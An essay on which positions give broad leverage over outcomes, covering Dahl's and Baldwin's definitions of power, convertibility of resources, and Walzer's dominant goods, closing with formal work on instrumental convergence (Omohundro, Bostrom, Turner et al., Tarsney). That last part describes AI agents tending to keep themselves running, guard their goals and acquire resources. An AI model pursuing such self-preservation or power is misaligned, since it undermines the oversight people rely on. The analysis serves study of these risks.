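# Which positions give broad leverage over future outcomes, and how actors come to hold them

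## Power, positions and the argument to be tested

Many social scientists use "power" to mean the ability to change how likely outcomes are. A minister who can make a bill more likely to pass has power over that bill, and so does a lobbyist who can make it less likely. Influence is another word for the same thing. Much of this power comes with positions, which are ownership stakes, offices or places in a network that give influence to whoever holds them. Positions differ enormously in reach. The owner of a village shop affects what the village eats, while whoever controls a state, a large pool of capital or the factories that equip other factories may affect farming, war, medicine and much else.

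Political scientists, economists, historians and philosophers have all written about how people come to hold such far-reaching positions and what follows when they do. One argument recurs in their work, though usually only in part: a few positions matter for nearly everything, so people with quite different aims will seek them, and those who succeed will mostly shape the long-run future. Nobody can test this argument while "power" can mean a gun, a general's rank or a won war, depending on the speaker, so the definitions come first.

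### Power as a difference between two probabilities

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl gave a definition that later writers still start from: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. He imagined a man on a street corner who commands all the drivers on the street to keep to the right. They all do, but the man has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who sends traffic left at a junction where most of it normally goes straight on does have power over the drivers.

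To put a number on this, let p1 be the probability that B does the thing if A acts, and p2 the probability that B does it if A does not. The amount of A's power is the difference, which Dahl wrote as M, for the German *Macht*:

M = p1 − p2

His example is a student called Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If a polite request from Dahl leaves the chance where it was, then by asking politely he has no power over Jones's reading. If a threat to fail Jones raises it to 99 in 100, M is 0.98. M can also fall below zero. A father who tells his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and thereby sends him off swimming, has what Dahl called negative power. (A father who noticed the pattern could presumably put it to use.)

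M is a difference in probability, so an actor with more influence can still fail to get its way. *Inter-nation influence revisited* (Baldwin, 1971) compares two countries that each want a foreign government to comply. One raises the chance of compliance from 0.1 to 0.9, but the government refuses. The other raises it from 0.8 to 0.9, and the government complies. The first country had eight times as much influence, but a count of successes would rank it second. *Power analysis* (Guzzini, 2010) describes a related mistake, the "benefit fallacy", of inferring that people have power because they benefit from an arrangement. This is a mistake because people can benefit from an arrangement they don't control, as free riders do.

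Dahl limited the power relation to human beings, partly to keep the task manageable. That limit seems too narrow for questions about the long run, because someone who dams a river changes the lives of people downstream without getting any of them to do anything. It is better to keep Dahl's subtraction but apply it to any outcome.

The subtraction also doesn't depend on what the actor intended. When the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, raises interest rates, it usually means to affect the American economy, but Baldwin points out in *Power and International Relations* that the effects reach the rest of the world. The bank has real influence there, but it isn't steering that influence. An argument about which actors get the future they want has to be about the influence they can steer.

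### Resources, and the positions that supply them

Dahl listed the resources an American president can use in dealing with a senator: jobs to hand out, the veto, invitations to White House conferences, a following among voters, charisma and charm. A resource is anything an actor can use to change an outcome. Dahl called these resources the base of power and stressed that they are inert, so a veto has no effect until a president uses it or lets people think he might.

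Some items on the list, such as the veto, come with the position and pass to the next president on inauguration day. Others, such as charm, belong to the person. Holding an office is also not the same as having power. Dahl imagined a company president who announces new policies and gets instant compliance from his top officials, but someone who looks into it finds that the head of the sales department had proposed every one of those policies to him.

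A resource can also fail to give its holder power. Guzzini retells an example from the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, in which a sentry points a gun at an unarmed intruder and orders him to halt. If the intruder halts, the gun may not be the reason, since he may be a soldier who stops because soldiers obey sentries. Or he may care more about getting in than about staying alive, so that the sentry has to shoot him. Bachrach and Baratz would not count the shooting as power, because the threat did not make him obey. It does count if power is defined by outcomes, because the intruder stays out, and Guzzini allows that it would also count under Max Weber's older definition.

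Baldwin's *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) argued that a thing is a resource only relative to some purpose. By his account, oil and uranium gave nobody power before the nineteenth century because nobody had a use for them. Nuclear weapons may deter an attack, but a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with them would certainly lose. Baldwin was writing a few years after the Vietnam War, which many people explained by saying that the United States had the power to win but lacked the will to use it. Guzzini objects that this explanation fits any result, since a strong country's defeat can always be put down to a failure to use its strength. Baldwin's own explanation was that means suited to one contest may not suit another. This claim can at least be tested, by specifying the contest in advance and checking the result.

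### Over whom, and over what

It follows, as Dahl and Baldwin both insisted, that anyone who claims an actor has power must say, or at least imply, over whom and with respect to what. The second part is scope, the range of matters that a given power can affect. For example, Baldwin notes that Japan may have more influence on economic questions than on military ones, and North Korea the reverse.

A study of the United States Senate shows why the rule matters. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 senators who had sat continuously from 1946 to 1954 by their influence over the Senate's votes, once for foreign policy and once for tax and economic policy. Of the 11 senators in the top group on foreign policy, only three were also among the 12 in the top group on tax. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about four. One of the three, Senator George, had served at least five years on both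 the Foreign Relations Committee and the Finance Committee, so his influence in both areas may have come from two narrow positions rather than one broad one.

Dahl himself pointed out a weakness in this ranking, which he called the problem of the chameleon. He had no record of what senators did before a vote, so he used the vote itself, and a senator who guessed the winning side and joined it would score as powerful. But a senator who did this on foreign policy would probably do it on tax too. That should make the two lists similar, and they were not.

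Dahl found much the same in New Haven. His book *Who Governs?* (1961), discussed at length in Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited*, examined decisions there on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and the most influential people differed from one to the next. Bachrach and Baratz objected that counting who gets proposals through misses the people who keep issues from coming up. The sociologist Steven Lukes later added people who shape what others want. Baldwin answers that these are disputes about measurement, and that Dahl's concept covers all three forms of power. He is probably right about the concept, but the measurement problem remains, and it matters a great deal for identifying positions with wide reach. The ability to keep issues off the agenda might well extend across many fields (areas of activity such as finance, manufacturing or war), and it leaves no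 vote to count.

Requiring every claim about power to name the people and the matter it concerns may also make it impossible to say that one position is broader than another. Guzzini thinks that this rule, pushed far enough, risks leaving no overall picture of power in a society. Dahl gave up on a single scale. He could make ten students turn up for an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit, but he saw no sensible way to say who had more power. Baldwin has argued that one cannot add up power as one adds up money.

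Breadth can still be compared without a single scale. On Dahl's narrowest test, A's scope is greater than B's if it includes everything in B's and at least one thing more. A looser test is to count the matters one is prepared to treat as comparable. Broad leverage means influence over outcomes in many fields that comes from holding one position. A claim that a position gives such leverage can rest on these modest comparisons, as long as whoever makes it is willing to list the fields.

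### Four properties of a position

Besides its scope, a position has a strength, a duration and a degree of transferability, and these vary separately. Strength is Dahl's M for the matters that the position touches. The owner of a patent on one drug can decide almost alone who may make it, but has no effect on the price of bread. A large machine-tool industry, which makes the lathes and grinders that other firms use to cut metal parts, has wide scope because cars, pumps, rifles and surgical instruments all depend on it indirectly. Few positions last as long as a religious office like the papacy, which has outlived most of the states it dealt with. The governor of a central bank has a great deal of influence that he cannot transfer. He helps set the interest rates that affect jobs and house prices across a country, but he cannot sell the post or pass it to an heir when his term ends.

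| Position | Strength | Scope | Duration | Can the holder pass it on? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patent on one drug | Very high over who may make the drug | One drug and the patients who need it | Usually 20 years from filing | Yes, by sale or by will |
| Central bank | High over short-term interest rates, lower over jobs and prices | Most of an economy, sometimes others too | Often generations for the bank, a few years for a governor | No, others choose the successor |
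| Large machine-tool industry | Moderate where buyers can turn to makers elsewhere | Most of manufacturing | As long as the skills and suppliers survive | Owners can sell the firms, but skilled workers may not stay |
| Religious office | High over committed believers, slight over everyone else | Worship, marriage, schooling, sometimes politics | Centuries for the office, often life for the holder | Seldom directly, though a pope appoints the cardinals who elect the next one |

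These judgements are rough, but they show that a position can outlast its holders. Each new pope may want something different from the last, so an office can be influential for a thousand years without any one person's aims having influence for that long.

It is also unclear whether the machine-tool industry is a position. Hundreds of firms with separate owners may have a large joint effect on manufacturing, but nobody controls that effect unless a government, a cartel or a dominant owner can make the firms act together. The same doubt applies to "finance", "the media" and anything else people call powerful without saying who directs it.

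### Two people with equal fortunes

Suppose two people inherit the same amount of money. One loves the craft of casting church bells. She buys old moulds, pays the last few founders to take apprentices and keeps a workshop going, and she has no regrets when the money runs out. The other wants a say in what his country decides thirty years from now, so he buys farmland, an ironworks and a share in a shipping line, and uses the profits to buy more of the same.

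An idiosyncratic actor pursues a particular activity or object for its own sake, whatever influence it brings, while an outcome-driven actor chooses what to acquire by its expected effect on later outcomes.

The story leaves open what he wants his country to decide. He might want lower taxes or a religious revival. Even a man who wanted bell-founding to flourish three centuries from now could sensibly buy the ironworks first and turn to bells later. So the distinction concerns how people choose and has little to do with how odd their tastes are. She isn't making a mistake either, since she got what she wanted.

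She may also gain influence by accident. Bell-founders knew how to cast large pieces of bronze, a skill rulers needed once they wanted cannon. Most people fall somewhere between outcome-driven and idiosyncratic, and many are, for example, outcome-driven about their business but idiosyncratic about their garden.

### The argument in four steps

With these terms the argument goes as follows.

1. Some positions carry influence into many fields.
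2. Actors with very different aims have reason to seek those positions.
3. Actors who seek them gain a growing share of them.
4. The gains last long enough to shape the long run.

If all of this holds, choices like the bell-lover's gradually stop affecting the future, which comes to depend mostly on what outcome-driven actors happen to want.

Each step of the argument can fail independently. Dahl's studies of the Senate and New Haven already count against the claim that broad positions exist, at least in those two places, but findings about an elected body that divides its work among committees may not apply to the ownership of heavy industry. Where broad positions do exist, an actor who could use one may still lack a good reason to pursue it. The effort of winning it may outweigh the benefit, and some actors, like the bell-lover, could achieve everything they care about without it.

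A hereditary monarchy shows how the third step can fail while the others hold. The throne gives influence over many fields, would be useful to all sorts of people, and may stay in one dynasty for centuries, but it goes to the eldest child even if that child doesn't want it. The third step can also fail when people seeking power spend their fortunes blocking one another. It holds for a speculator who multiplies his money for twenty years and then loses it in a crash, because his seeking worked even though the gains did not last.

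The uncertainty in the steps also compounds. If each of the four steps has a 70 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the whole argument has about a 24 per cent chance. The consequences depend on which step fails. If broad positions exist and reward the people who seek them, but nobody keeps them for long, power keeps passing between outcome-driven actors without any one set of aims winning. If there are no broad positions, each field has its own dominant actors, possibly for a very long time, and they have little influence over other fields.

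## When a resource in one field buys influence in another

Baldwin used two cases in 1979 to show that political resources are much harder to exchange than economic ones. The owner of an oil field who would rather own a factory can sell the field and buy a factory. A government that has enough nuclear missiles to deter an attack, and would like to lead the world's poorer countries, can't make a similar exchange. Political scientists use the term "fungibility" for how readily an actor can turn a resource in one field into influence in another. A plainer word is "convertibility".

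Some positions give direct influence over many fields, such as an office with authority over both taxes and the army. But someone who starts with a narrower resource, such as a fortune or a regiment, can influence other fields only as far as they can convert that resource into influence there.

### A bridge hand at a poker table

Baldwin started from what he called the paradox of unrealized power, in which countries with enormous resources repeatedly fail to get their way with countries that have very few. He thought the likelier reason was that the strong country's resources suited a different task, like a great bridge hand in a game of poker. The usual explanation, including for the American defeat in Vietnam, is that the strong country used its resources badly. In his view, American resources were very good for deterring an attack on the United States, but American leaders in Vietnam were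 trying to win the loyalty of a population on the other side of the Pacific.

A resource suited to one task can be useless for another. When North Korea seized the American spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968, aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs were no help for a rescue at short notice. Baldwin later added that such aircraft may be worse than useless if the crews have no time to replace the nuclear bombs with ordinary ones.

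So a resource can become a liability when its holder enters a different contest. Baldwin paired the joke about the New Haven candidate with a more realistic example, in which having nuclear weapons makes it harder for a country to get one of its citizens elected Secretary-General of the United Nations.

Baldwin did allow that some resources convert better than others. He expected money, time, information and a reputation for making credible threats or promises to rank high, and two-headed goats, hula hoops and the jawbones of asses to rank low. But he thought that no political resource came close to what money can do in a market. (Money is on his political list too, but it presumably buys support in a parliament less reliably than it buys bread.)

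If Baldwin was right, saving up power differs from saving up money. Money that a household sets aside for a disaster can also cover a small mishap, but a government that prepares for the worst may be less able to deal with milder problems. In his examples, preparing for a seven-year famine makes it harder to resist poor countries' demands for food aid, and preparing for self-sufficiency can weaken a country's bargaining position in trade talks.

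Ray Cline, a former deputy director of the CIA, had put the opposite view into a formula in his *World Power Assessment* (1975):

P = (C + E + M) × (S + W)

P is a country's perceived power, C its population and territory, E its economic capability, M its military capability, S its strategic purpose and W its will to pursue that purpose. Cline scored forty countries and gave the United States 35 and the Soviet Union 67.5. Adding C, E and M makes the strong assumption that a country can lose ten points of military capability, gain ten points of territory and be exactly as powerful as before, whatever it is trying to do. Cline also gave high marks for clear plans of international aggrandizement, so he scored Soviet strategy at 0.8 and American strategy at 0.3. The Soviet Union no longer existed sixteen years later, which casts some doubt on his scores but doesn't refute every possible scoring.

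Baldwin wanted analysts to assume that a resource works only in its own setting until somebody shows otherwise. Guzzini objects that an analyst who must study both parties' values before calling anything a resource may end up with findings about one case and no predictions. Baldwin answers that she can describe the contest as broadly as she likes, and that she will judge an architect's materials better if she knows whether he plans a birdhouse or a cathedral. This answer works well when the actor has a plan, but it helps less when an actor gathers resources first and decides later how to use them. The analyst then has to ask in how many of the likely contests a resource would help, which is again a question about convertibility.

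### Money and political favours

In the 1960s the social scientists Talcott Parsons and Karl Deutsch described power as the currency of politics. Baldwin, in *Money and Power* (1971), objected that they had confused money, which is a thing people can hold, with purchasing power, which is a relation between a buyer and a seller. Robinson Crusoe had no purchasing power until Friday arrived. The economic counterpart of political power is therefore purchasing power, and what, if anything, serves as money in politics remains an open question.

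Something works as money when people accept it in order to pass it on. A hungry shoemaker who swaps shoes for apples is bartering. If he isn't hungry but takes the apples because he expects the baker to accept them, the apples have begun to be money. Baldwin treated "moneyness" as a matter of degree, and noted that woodpecker scalps have had it at some times and not at others. Ordinary money has limits too. An American quarter won't work in a French vending machine, and most people cannot buy nerve gas or certain kinds of friendship at any price. Cash also isn't always necessary, since a customer who looks honest can sometimes get what he wants without it.

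Most political favours seem to be traded only by barter. A senator who is owed a favour by one colleague can rarely trade it to another, because its value depends on who owes it and to whom.

According to Guzzini, the French political thinker Raymond Aron argued that statesmen have no common scale like the prices economists use to compare a person's competing wants. Even weapons of mass destruction may not help much in getting another state to change its monetary policy. Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power among states, answered that diplomats have often agreed on rough measures of power. Guzzini responds that such an agreement is a convention and lasts only while people accept it. Money also rests on a convention, but a much sturdier one.

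### Force in the background

The political scientist Robert Art (1996) took the other side in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force*, arguing that military force is convertible because it underlies bargains that are not about war. Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, had similarly written that the possible use of force is always in the background of international politics. This could work in at least two ways. A government might link two issues openly, by telling an ally that protection depends on the ally's trade policy. Or the weaker side might give way without any mention of troops, because both sides know who protects whom.

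In 1967, American military protection apparently helped to shape West Germany's monetary policy. While Washington and Bonn were negotiating over who would pay for the American troops stationed there, the president of the West German central bank promised in writing to keep holding dollars instead of exchanging them for American gold. Baldwin could accept this case without giving up much, though, because the influence depended on West Germany's need for protection. The same troops would have given Washington no such influence over a country that felt safe without them.

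Baldwin answered Art in *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999), and Art replied in the same issue of *Security Studies* with *Force and fungibility reconsidered* (1999). Baldwin disputes a claim he attributes to both Art and Waltz, that resources become more convertible as an actor has more of them. He thinks this is either a confusion or an argument that nobody has yet spelled out. Convertibility concerns what an actor can do with a given amount. Rich people can buy more than poor people, but a rich person's dollar is no more convertible than a poor person's.

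Baldwin is mostly right about the dollar, but the amount could still matter in one fairly simple way. If a newspaper costs fifty million dollars, a dollar that is part of a large fortune can help buy it, while a lone dollar can't. Even if Baldwin's definition stands, the amount matters for broad leverage. Suppose a resource loses nine-tenths of its value when it is moved into another field. Someone who brings 1,000 units still arrives with 100, which is more than a local rival who has 50. Baldwin himself grants that, other things being equal, countries with large economies are likely to influence more people on more issues than countries with small ones. So an actor with a large amount of a resource that converts poorly may still gain influence in many fields, though much of the resource is wasted.

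Nuclear weapons are a harder case for Art. According to a summary on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined a set of international crises and found that threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. They concluded that nuclear weapons are extremely useful for deterring attacks but do little to make an opponent give something up. The rival theory is that a state with more of these weapons can run greater risks in a crisis, so its opponent doesn't expect it to back down. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, Sechser and Fuhrmann describe their dispute with the political scientist Matthew Kroenig as one over whether the weapons can coerce as well as deter. A rejoinder on the same blog objected that no credible scholar thinks it is easy to threaten nuclear use, and that theorists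 such as Thomas Schelling had found ways to make the threat more believable. Since specialists disagree about whether weapons that deter attacks also help a state win a crisis, which is a closely related use, anyone who claims that they help in trade talks needs good evidence.

Territory is a better example for Art's argument. Fearon, in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1997), notes that states bargain over land by threatening war, and that the land they gain can later increase their military strength, for instance through its people and industry. A state can therefore convert force into land, and then convert part of the land's value back into force.

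Baldwin's account fits cases where the militarily powerful state wanted something that fear and protection don't produce, such as loyalty in Vietnam or a majority at the United Nations. Art's account fits cases where the other side already depended on that state. The same kind of dependence explains why control of a supply network can give influence over a customer's politics. It is also a reason to consider what the other side can't do without before comparing military strength.

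### Goods that command other goods

The political philosopher Michael Walzer studied how people convert one good into others within a single society, and wanted less of it. *Michael Walzer's Republican Theory of Distributive Justice* (Knoll, 2019) explains the theory in his book *Spheres of Justice* (1983). Walzer called a good dominant if having it is enough to get a wide range of other goods. Noble birth, land, capital, education, divine grace and state power have all been dominant somewhere. George Pullman, who made railway carriages, tried to use such a good to run the lives of the workers in the town he built around his factory, until the courts checked him.

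Dominance is different from monopoly, in which one person or group holds a good against all rivals. Grandmasters have a monopoly on the highest chess title, but it gets them very little else. Money in a rich country is dominant even though millions of people have some.

Many egalitarians respond to a dominant good by trying to share it out equally. Walzer expected such equality to break down quickly unless the state kept intervening. He preferred what he called complex equality, in which people may be unequal within each field, or sphere, but may not carry an advantage from one into another. One citizen may win an election against another, but his office should not get him better medical care or his children a better school.

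He condemned getting one good merely because one has another. Measuring convertibility also requires knowing whether having one good led a person to get the other. Healthy, clever and energetic people might do well in business, politics and science without using success in one to gain success in another. Finding the same names at the top of several fields is therefore weak evidence that influence moves between them.

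A society could stop advantages in one sphere from buying advantages in another and still see the same people win in all of them, which is also a difficulty for Walzer. Richard Arneson, an egalitarian philosopher, criticized complex equality, and they argued partly over whether it deserves to be called equality. Walzer replied that it does, because "complex" qualifies "equality" and does not replace it. He wrote that people would be more equal on some measure than they are now, and that this would show in a steep decline in the dominance of some people over others. That is partly a prediction, and it seems to depend on talent and luck being spread fairly widely.

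### Blocking the exchange

Walzer proposed blocking certain exchanges, and he listed things that money should not be able to buy. Bans on selling votes and offices are examples. Until 1871 most British army officers could buy their commissions, so a rich family could turn money into military rank at a roughly known price. After the ban, families could still pay for schooling that helped a young man pass the examinations, but this took longer and was less certain to work.

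A ban on buying votes makes the deal hard to enforce, especially where the ballot is secret. The buyer can't see how the seller voted, and no court will give him his money back. Such bans rarely stop people from turning money into political influence altogether, but they make it more expensive and less reliable.

The sociologist James Coleman asked in *Political Money* (1970) which differences between money and political power are intrinsic to political transactions and which are accidental. The ban on selling votes looks accidental, since a legislature could repeal it. So part of the low convertibility that Baldwin found in politics may come from laws, which people with enough influence can change.

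The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin reviewed Walzer's book in The New York Review of Books in April 1983 and pointed to a way around the ban. He wrote that wealth influences politics in the United States mainly by buying television time, not votes. Those who want to limit campaign spending say money should not buy office, while their opponents say limits violate property rights and free speech.

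This was part of a wider objection. Walzer relied on a society's shared understandings to settle how it should distribute each good, but Dworkin thought a society that is arguing about the distribution has no such understanding to consult. His main example was medicine. American governments paid for some care for old and poor people, and the rich bought better care for themselves. One could read that as distribution by need with lapses, or as a market with exceptions. Dworkin also complained that, under Walzer's theory, a caste system would be just in any society whose traditions accepted it.

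The New York Review of Books printed Walzer's reply that July. He argued that people who disagree within a tradition are interpreting something they share. Both sides in the American quarrel over affirmative action, for example, accepted that jobs have something to do with talent and performance. He compared his method to that of Hercules, Dworkin's imaginary judge, who decides hard cases by looking for the principles that underlie the existing law. Dworkin answered that when several sets of principles fit the law about equally well, Hercules chooses the one closest to abstract justice. Walzer could not take this step, Dworkin said, without giving up the claim that justice depends on convention.

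Dworkin seems to have the stronger argument about justice, but the idea of a dominant good survives his criticism because one can find out what money buys in a country without first deciding what it ought to buy. As his remark about television illustrates, banning one exchange does little if a related legal purchase has nearly the same effect.

### What makes a resource convertible

These disputes suggest that a resource in one field can buy influence in another when four conditions hold: many people will accept the resource or change what they do because of it, it is easy to move from one use to another, rules against the exchange are weak, and using the resource does not destroy its value. Money meets the last condition even though the buyer parts with it, because ten dollars usually gets the buyer about ten dollars' worth of something else. A priest's forgiveness may not meet it, because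 people may stop believing in forgiveness that is sold.

| Resource | Willing takers | Cost of moving it | Rules against exchange | Value when used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Almost everyone who uses the currency | Very low | Bans on buying votes, offices and verdicts | Mostly kept, in the form of what it buys |
| Nuclear weapons | Few beyond enemies who might attack and allies who want protection | Very high | Treaties against passing them on | Kept while deterrence works, lost if the holder has to fire them |
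| Fame | Many, while an audience cares | Low for advertising, higher for winning office | Few | Grows with some uses, wears thin with others |
| High office | Anyone who needs a decision from it | Low within its authority, higher outside | Laws against bribery and conflicts of interest | Favours may cost support, and a scandal can end the tenure |

The ratings are rough, but money ranks as the most convertible resource and nuclear weapons as the least, as Baldwin would expect. Money's convertibility depends on people expecting others to accept it. During the German inflation of 1923, farmers refused to sell their crops for banknotes, so a family that had saved money could no longer count on buying food with it.

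It is harder to judge how easily fame converts into political influence. Volodymyr Zelensky played a president in a television comedy before Ukrainians elected him president in 2019. Such memorable cases probably make fame seem easier to convert than it is, because few people remember the celebrities who ran and lost.

The four conditions fit trades better than they fit other kinds of influence. Baldwin lists a reputation for carrying out threats among the highly convertible resources, but its owner can't sell it. It is useful in many contests because people in all of them have heard of it, and a successful threat doesn't use it up.

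The conditions also leave out the power to change the rules, so they probably understate the influence of high office. Walzer relied on political power to protect the boundaries between spheres, but he admitted that officials can also use it to cross them, and Knoll objects that he never explained how to prevent this. A minister who can't legally sell a licence today may be able to change the law on licences or appoint the people who enforce it. A rich person who wants the law changed or a particular enforcer appointed first has to persuade an official with that authority.

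## Why power is useful for almost any goal

Money is useful to people with opposing goals, such as a missionary who wants to print Bibles and an atheist who wants to print pamphlets against them. Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the general claim that certain means are useful for almost any final goal, so many different agents have reason to pursue them. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an agent is anything that chooses means to ends, such as a person, a firm or a state.

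If broad positions, like money, are useful for almost any goal, actors with very different aims have a reason to seek the same ones. Most of the careful work on this claim comes from people worried about artificial intelligence, who wanted to know what they could predict about a machine whose goals might be unlike any human's. Little of their reasoning depends on the agent being a machine.

### From drives to a thesis

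In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI system would try to keep itself running, protect its goals from change and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "basic AI drives". In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) agreed with the idea but thought the word "drives" was misleading. He noted that most people have a reason to file a tax return, because not filing causes trouble that interferes with their other goals, but nobody feels a drive to do it.

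In his own version of the argument, Bostrom claims that attaining certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue those things. Much of the later dispute is about whether the second claim follows from the first.

Bostrom paired this with the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant mind might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Even this mind would have a reason to survive, since it can't count sand otherwise, and a reason to keep its goal, since a future self that had lost interest in sand would count less of it. Bostrom allowed exceptions to the second reason. For example, an agent that wants others to trust it might adopt keeping its promises as a new final goal and let them check that it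 has. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* goes further and argues that being rational about means doesn't require anyone to preserve their goals at all. If that is right, an actor could rationally gain a powerful position for one goal and then use it for another.

### Regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, made the part about resources precise. They modeled a universe divided into separate regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on how much it puts there. Its actions change the region and may use up or produce resources. The agent follows a plan that maximizes the sum of its scores for each region's final condition.

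The agent may have a reason to enter a region even if it scores every outcome there the same. Some plans return at least as many resources as they use, as solar panels generate at least as much energy as went into making them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares called such a plan a "cheap lunch". They proved that if the resources it returns let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes resources from the region.

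The result also covers an agent that cares about the region a little. Let u be the best score it can get elsewhere without the region's resources, U a score it can get elsewhere with them, and Δ the largest difference that events in the region can make to the region's own score. The agent takes the resources whenever

U > u + Δ

For example, a railway company that needs timber will fell a forest that its directors never think about. If they value the standing forest more than the timber, they may leave it alone.

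Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrated this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of zeros and ones. The agent can burn a digit for a unit of energy and spend it turning a zero into a one elsewhere. It wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. In a region it doesn't care about, it burns every digit or all but one, provided there are enough zeros elsewhere to convert. In a region it does care about, it leaves at most one zero, and every other digit ends up as a one or burnt. In both cases, inhabitants who liked the old pattern lose it.

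Some earlier writers had expected clever agents to trade and cooperate instead. In this model, the agent trades only while trading brings in more than taking would. That seems right for an agent that can do either and has no scruples. But only one agent in the model makes choices, and everyone else is part of an environment whose reactions that agent can foresee. If a state seizes its neighbour's mines, its other neighbours may arm against it, but the model includes this only if someone writes it into the rules for how resources grow and shrink.

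### An average over many goals

Resources are one source of power among several. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and gave it a number:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present situation. The reward function R gives every situation a number for how much the agent likes being in it. The discount factor γ is the weight the agent gives to a benefit one period later relative to the same benefit now, so a higher γ means more patience. V(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward that an agent with reward function R could collect from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. E is an average over many reward functions, each weighted by how likely it is. The fraction at the front converts the total into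 roughly a reward per period, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose an heir must choose between entering a monastery he can never leave and staying outside, where he can become either a merchant or a soldier. Nobody knows his tastes, so suppose the reward of each life is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. His POWER, the average reward of the best life still open to him, is 1/2 in the monastery and 2/3 outside, where he can take the better of two lives. With n lives to choose from, it would be n/(n + 1), so nine lives give 0.9 and a tenth adds less than 0.01. On these assumptions, an agent that already has many options gains very little from another one.

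We can't infer what most goals favour from an average over goals, so Turner and colleagues took a single reward function and shuffled which situation gets which reward. Suppose the heir's three lives have rewards of 3, 1 and 0. These rewards can be assigned in six ways. The monastery gets the 3 in two of them and an outside life gets it in the other four, so staying outside is best in most of them.

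"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that, across all the ways of shuffling a set of rewards among outcomes, the choice with more options is best at least as often as the other choice. The exact condition is that the futures open after one choice include a relabelled copy of the futures open after the other, and that the agent can't reach either set by another route. Suppose an agent can enter a monastery or stay outside, where it could become a merchant. Take any shuffle that makes the monastery best and swap the monastery's reward with the merchant's, and you get a shuffle that makes staying outside best. Each shuffle that favors the monastery is paired with a different one that favors staying outside, so staying outside is best in at least as many shuffles.

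This holds for any degree of patience, but few real choices are so symmetrical. Turner and colleagues therefore proved another version, with looser conditions, for a perfectly patient agent that cares only about its average reward over an endless future. Under most shuffles, such an agent avoids ending up permanently in any one situation if it has several others to settle in. For example, under most ways of scoring Pac-Man, including ways quite unlike the usual one, it is best not to let the ghosts catch you immediately.

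The theorems assume a finite number of situations and an agent that always chooses perfectly. They don't establish that agents will hoard resources at other people's expense, which Turner and colleagues offered only as a conjecture about very patient agents. The researchers also described an environment in which moving to the situation with more POWER isn't the best choice for most goals. This can happen because POWER is an average, so a few goals that benefit enormously can raise it even if most don't benefit.

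### An agent with random goals

The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power without relying on separate regions or on rewards collected period by period. In his model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. The agent's power at any point in the tree depends on the lotteries it can obtain from there, where a lottery assigns a probability to every outcome. A larger set of lotteries means more power. This is close to Dahl's idea of power as a difference in probability, but it covers everything the agent could do from a position rather than the effect of one act.

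To represent ignorance about goals, Tarsney used a "random agent". It maximises expected utility, which is the value it places on each outcome weighted by the outcome's probability. The values come from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- Swapping values between outcomes never makes a set of values more or less likely, so no outcome has an advantage from the start.
- Every range of values has some chance of occurring.
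- The chance that the agent likes all outcomes equally is zero, since such an agent would have no goal.

If two options are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

Convergence comes in three strengths. When one of two options gives more power, a random agent may be at least as likely to choose that option as the other (weak convergence), more likely to choose it (strict), or certain to choose it, meaning with probability 1 (absolute). The strength depends on the definition of "more power".

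| Kind of power | Option A gives more power than option B if | Convergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery in B and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | A lets the agent move a little away from any lottery in B, in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | After some swapping of outcomes, A offers every lottery in B and at least one more | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | The same swapping leaves B inside A with room to spare in every direction | Strict |

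Under the inclusion test, if A contains every lottery in B plus an extra one, A can't be worse for the agent, because whatever it likes best in B is also in A. For some goals, the extra lottery is better. Survival usually counts as more power in this sense, because a survivor can do nothing and get roughly the future that would have followed its death. Free information also counts, because the agent can always ignore it. Money would meet the stricter test of interiority if it helped a little with every possible aim, though Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation.

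In practice, one option rarely includes all the outcomes of another, because choosing one thing generally means giving up something else. Permuted inclusion avoids this problem by considering only how much influence the agent has, not which outcomes it can influence, but it predicts much less.

Suppose a town will build a library, a swimming pool or a car park, and a resident can join one of two committees. On the first, she has no influence, and the chances are 1/2 for the library, 1/3 for the pool and 1/6 for the car park. On the second, she can choose between two plans. One gives the library a 1/3 chance, the pool 1/2 and the car park 1/6, and the other gives them 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the library's and pool's chances on the first committee produces the first of these plans. Because the second committee also offers another plan, it is more powerful by permuted inclusion.

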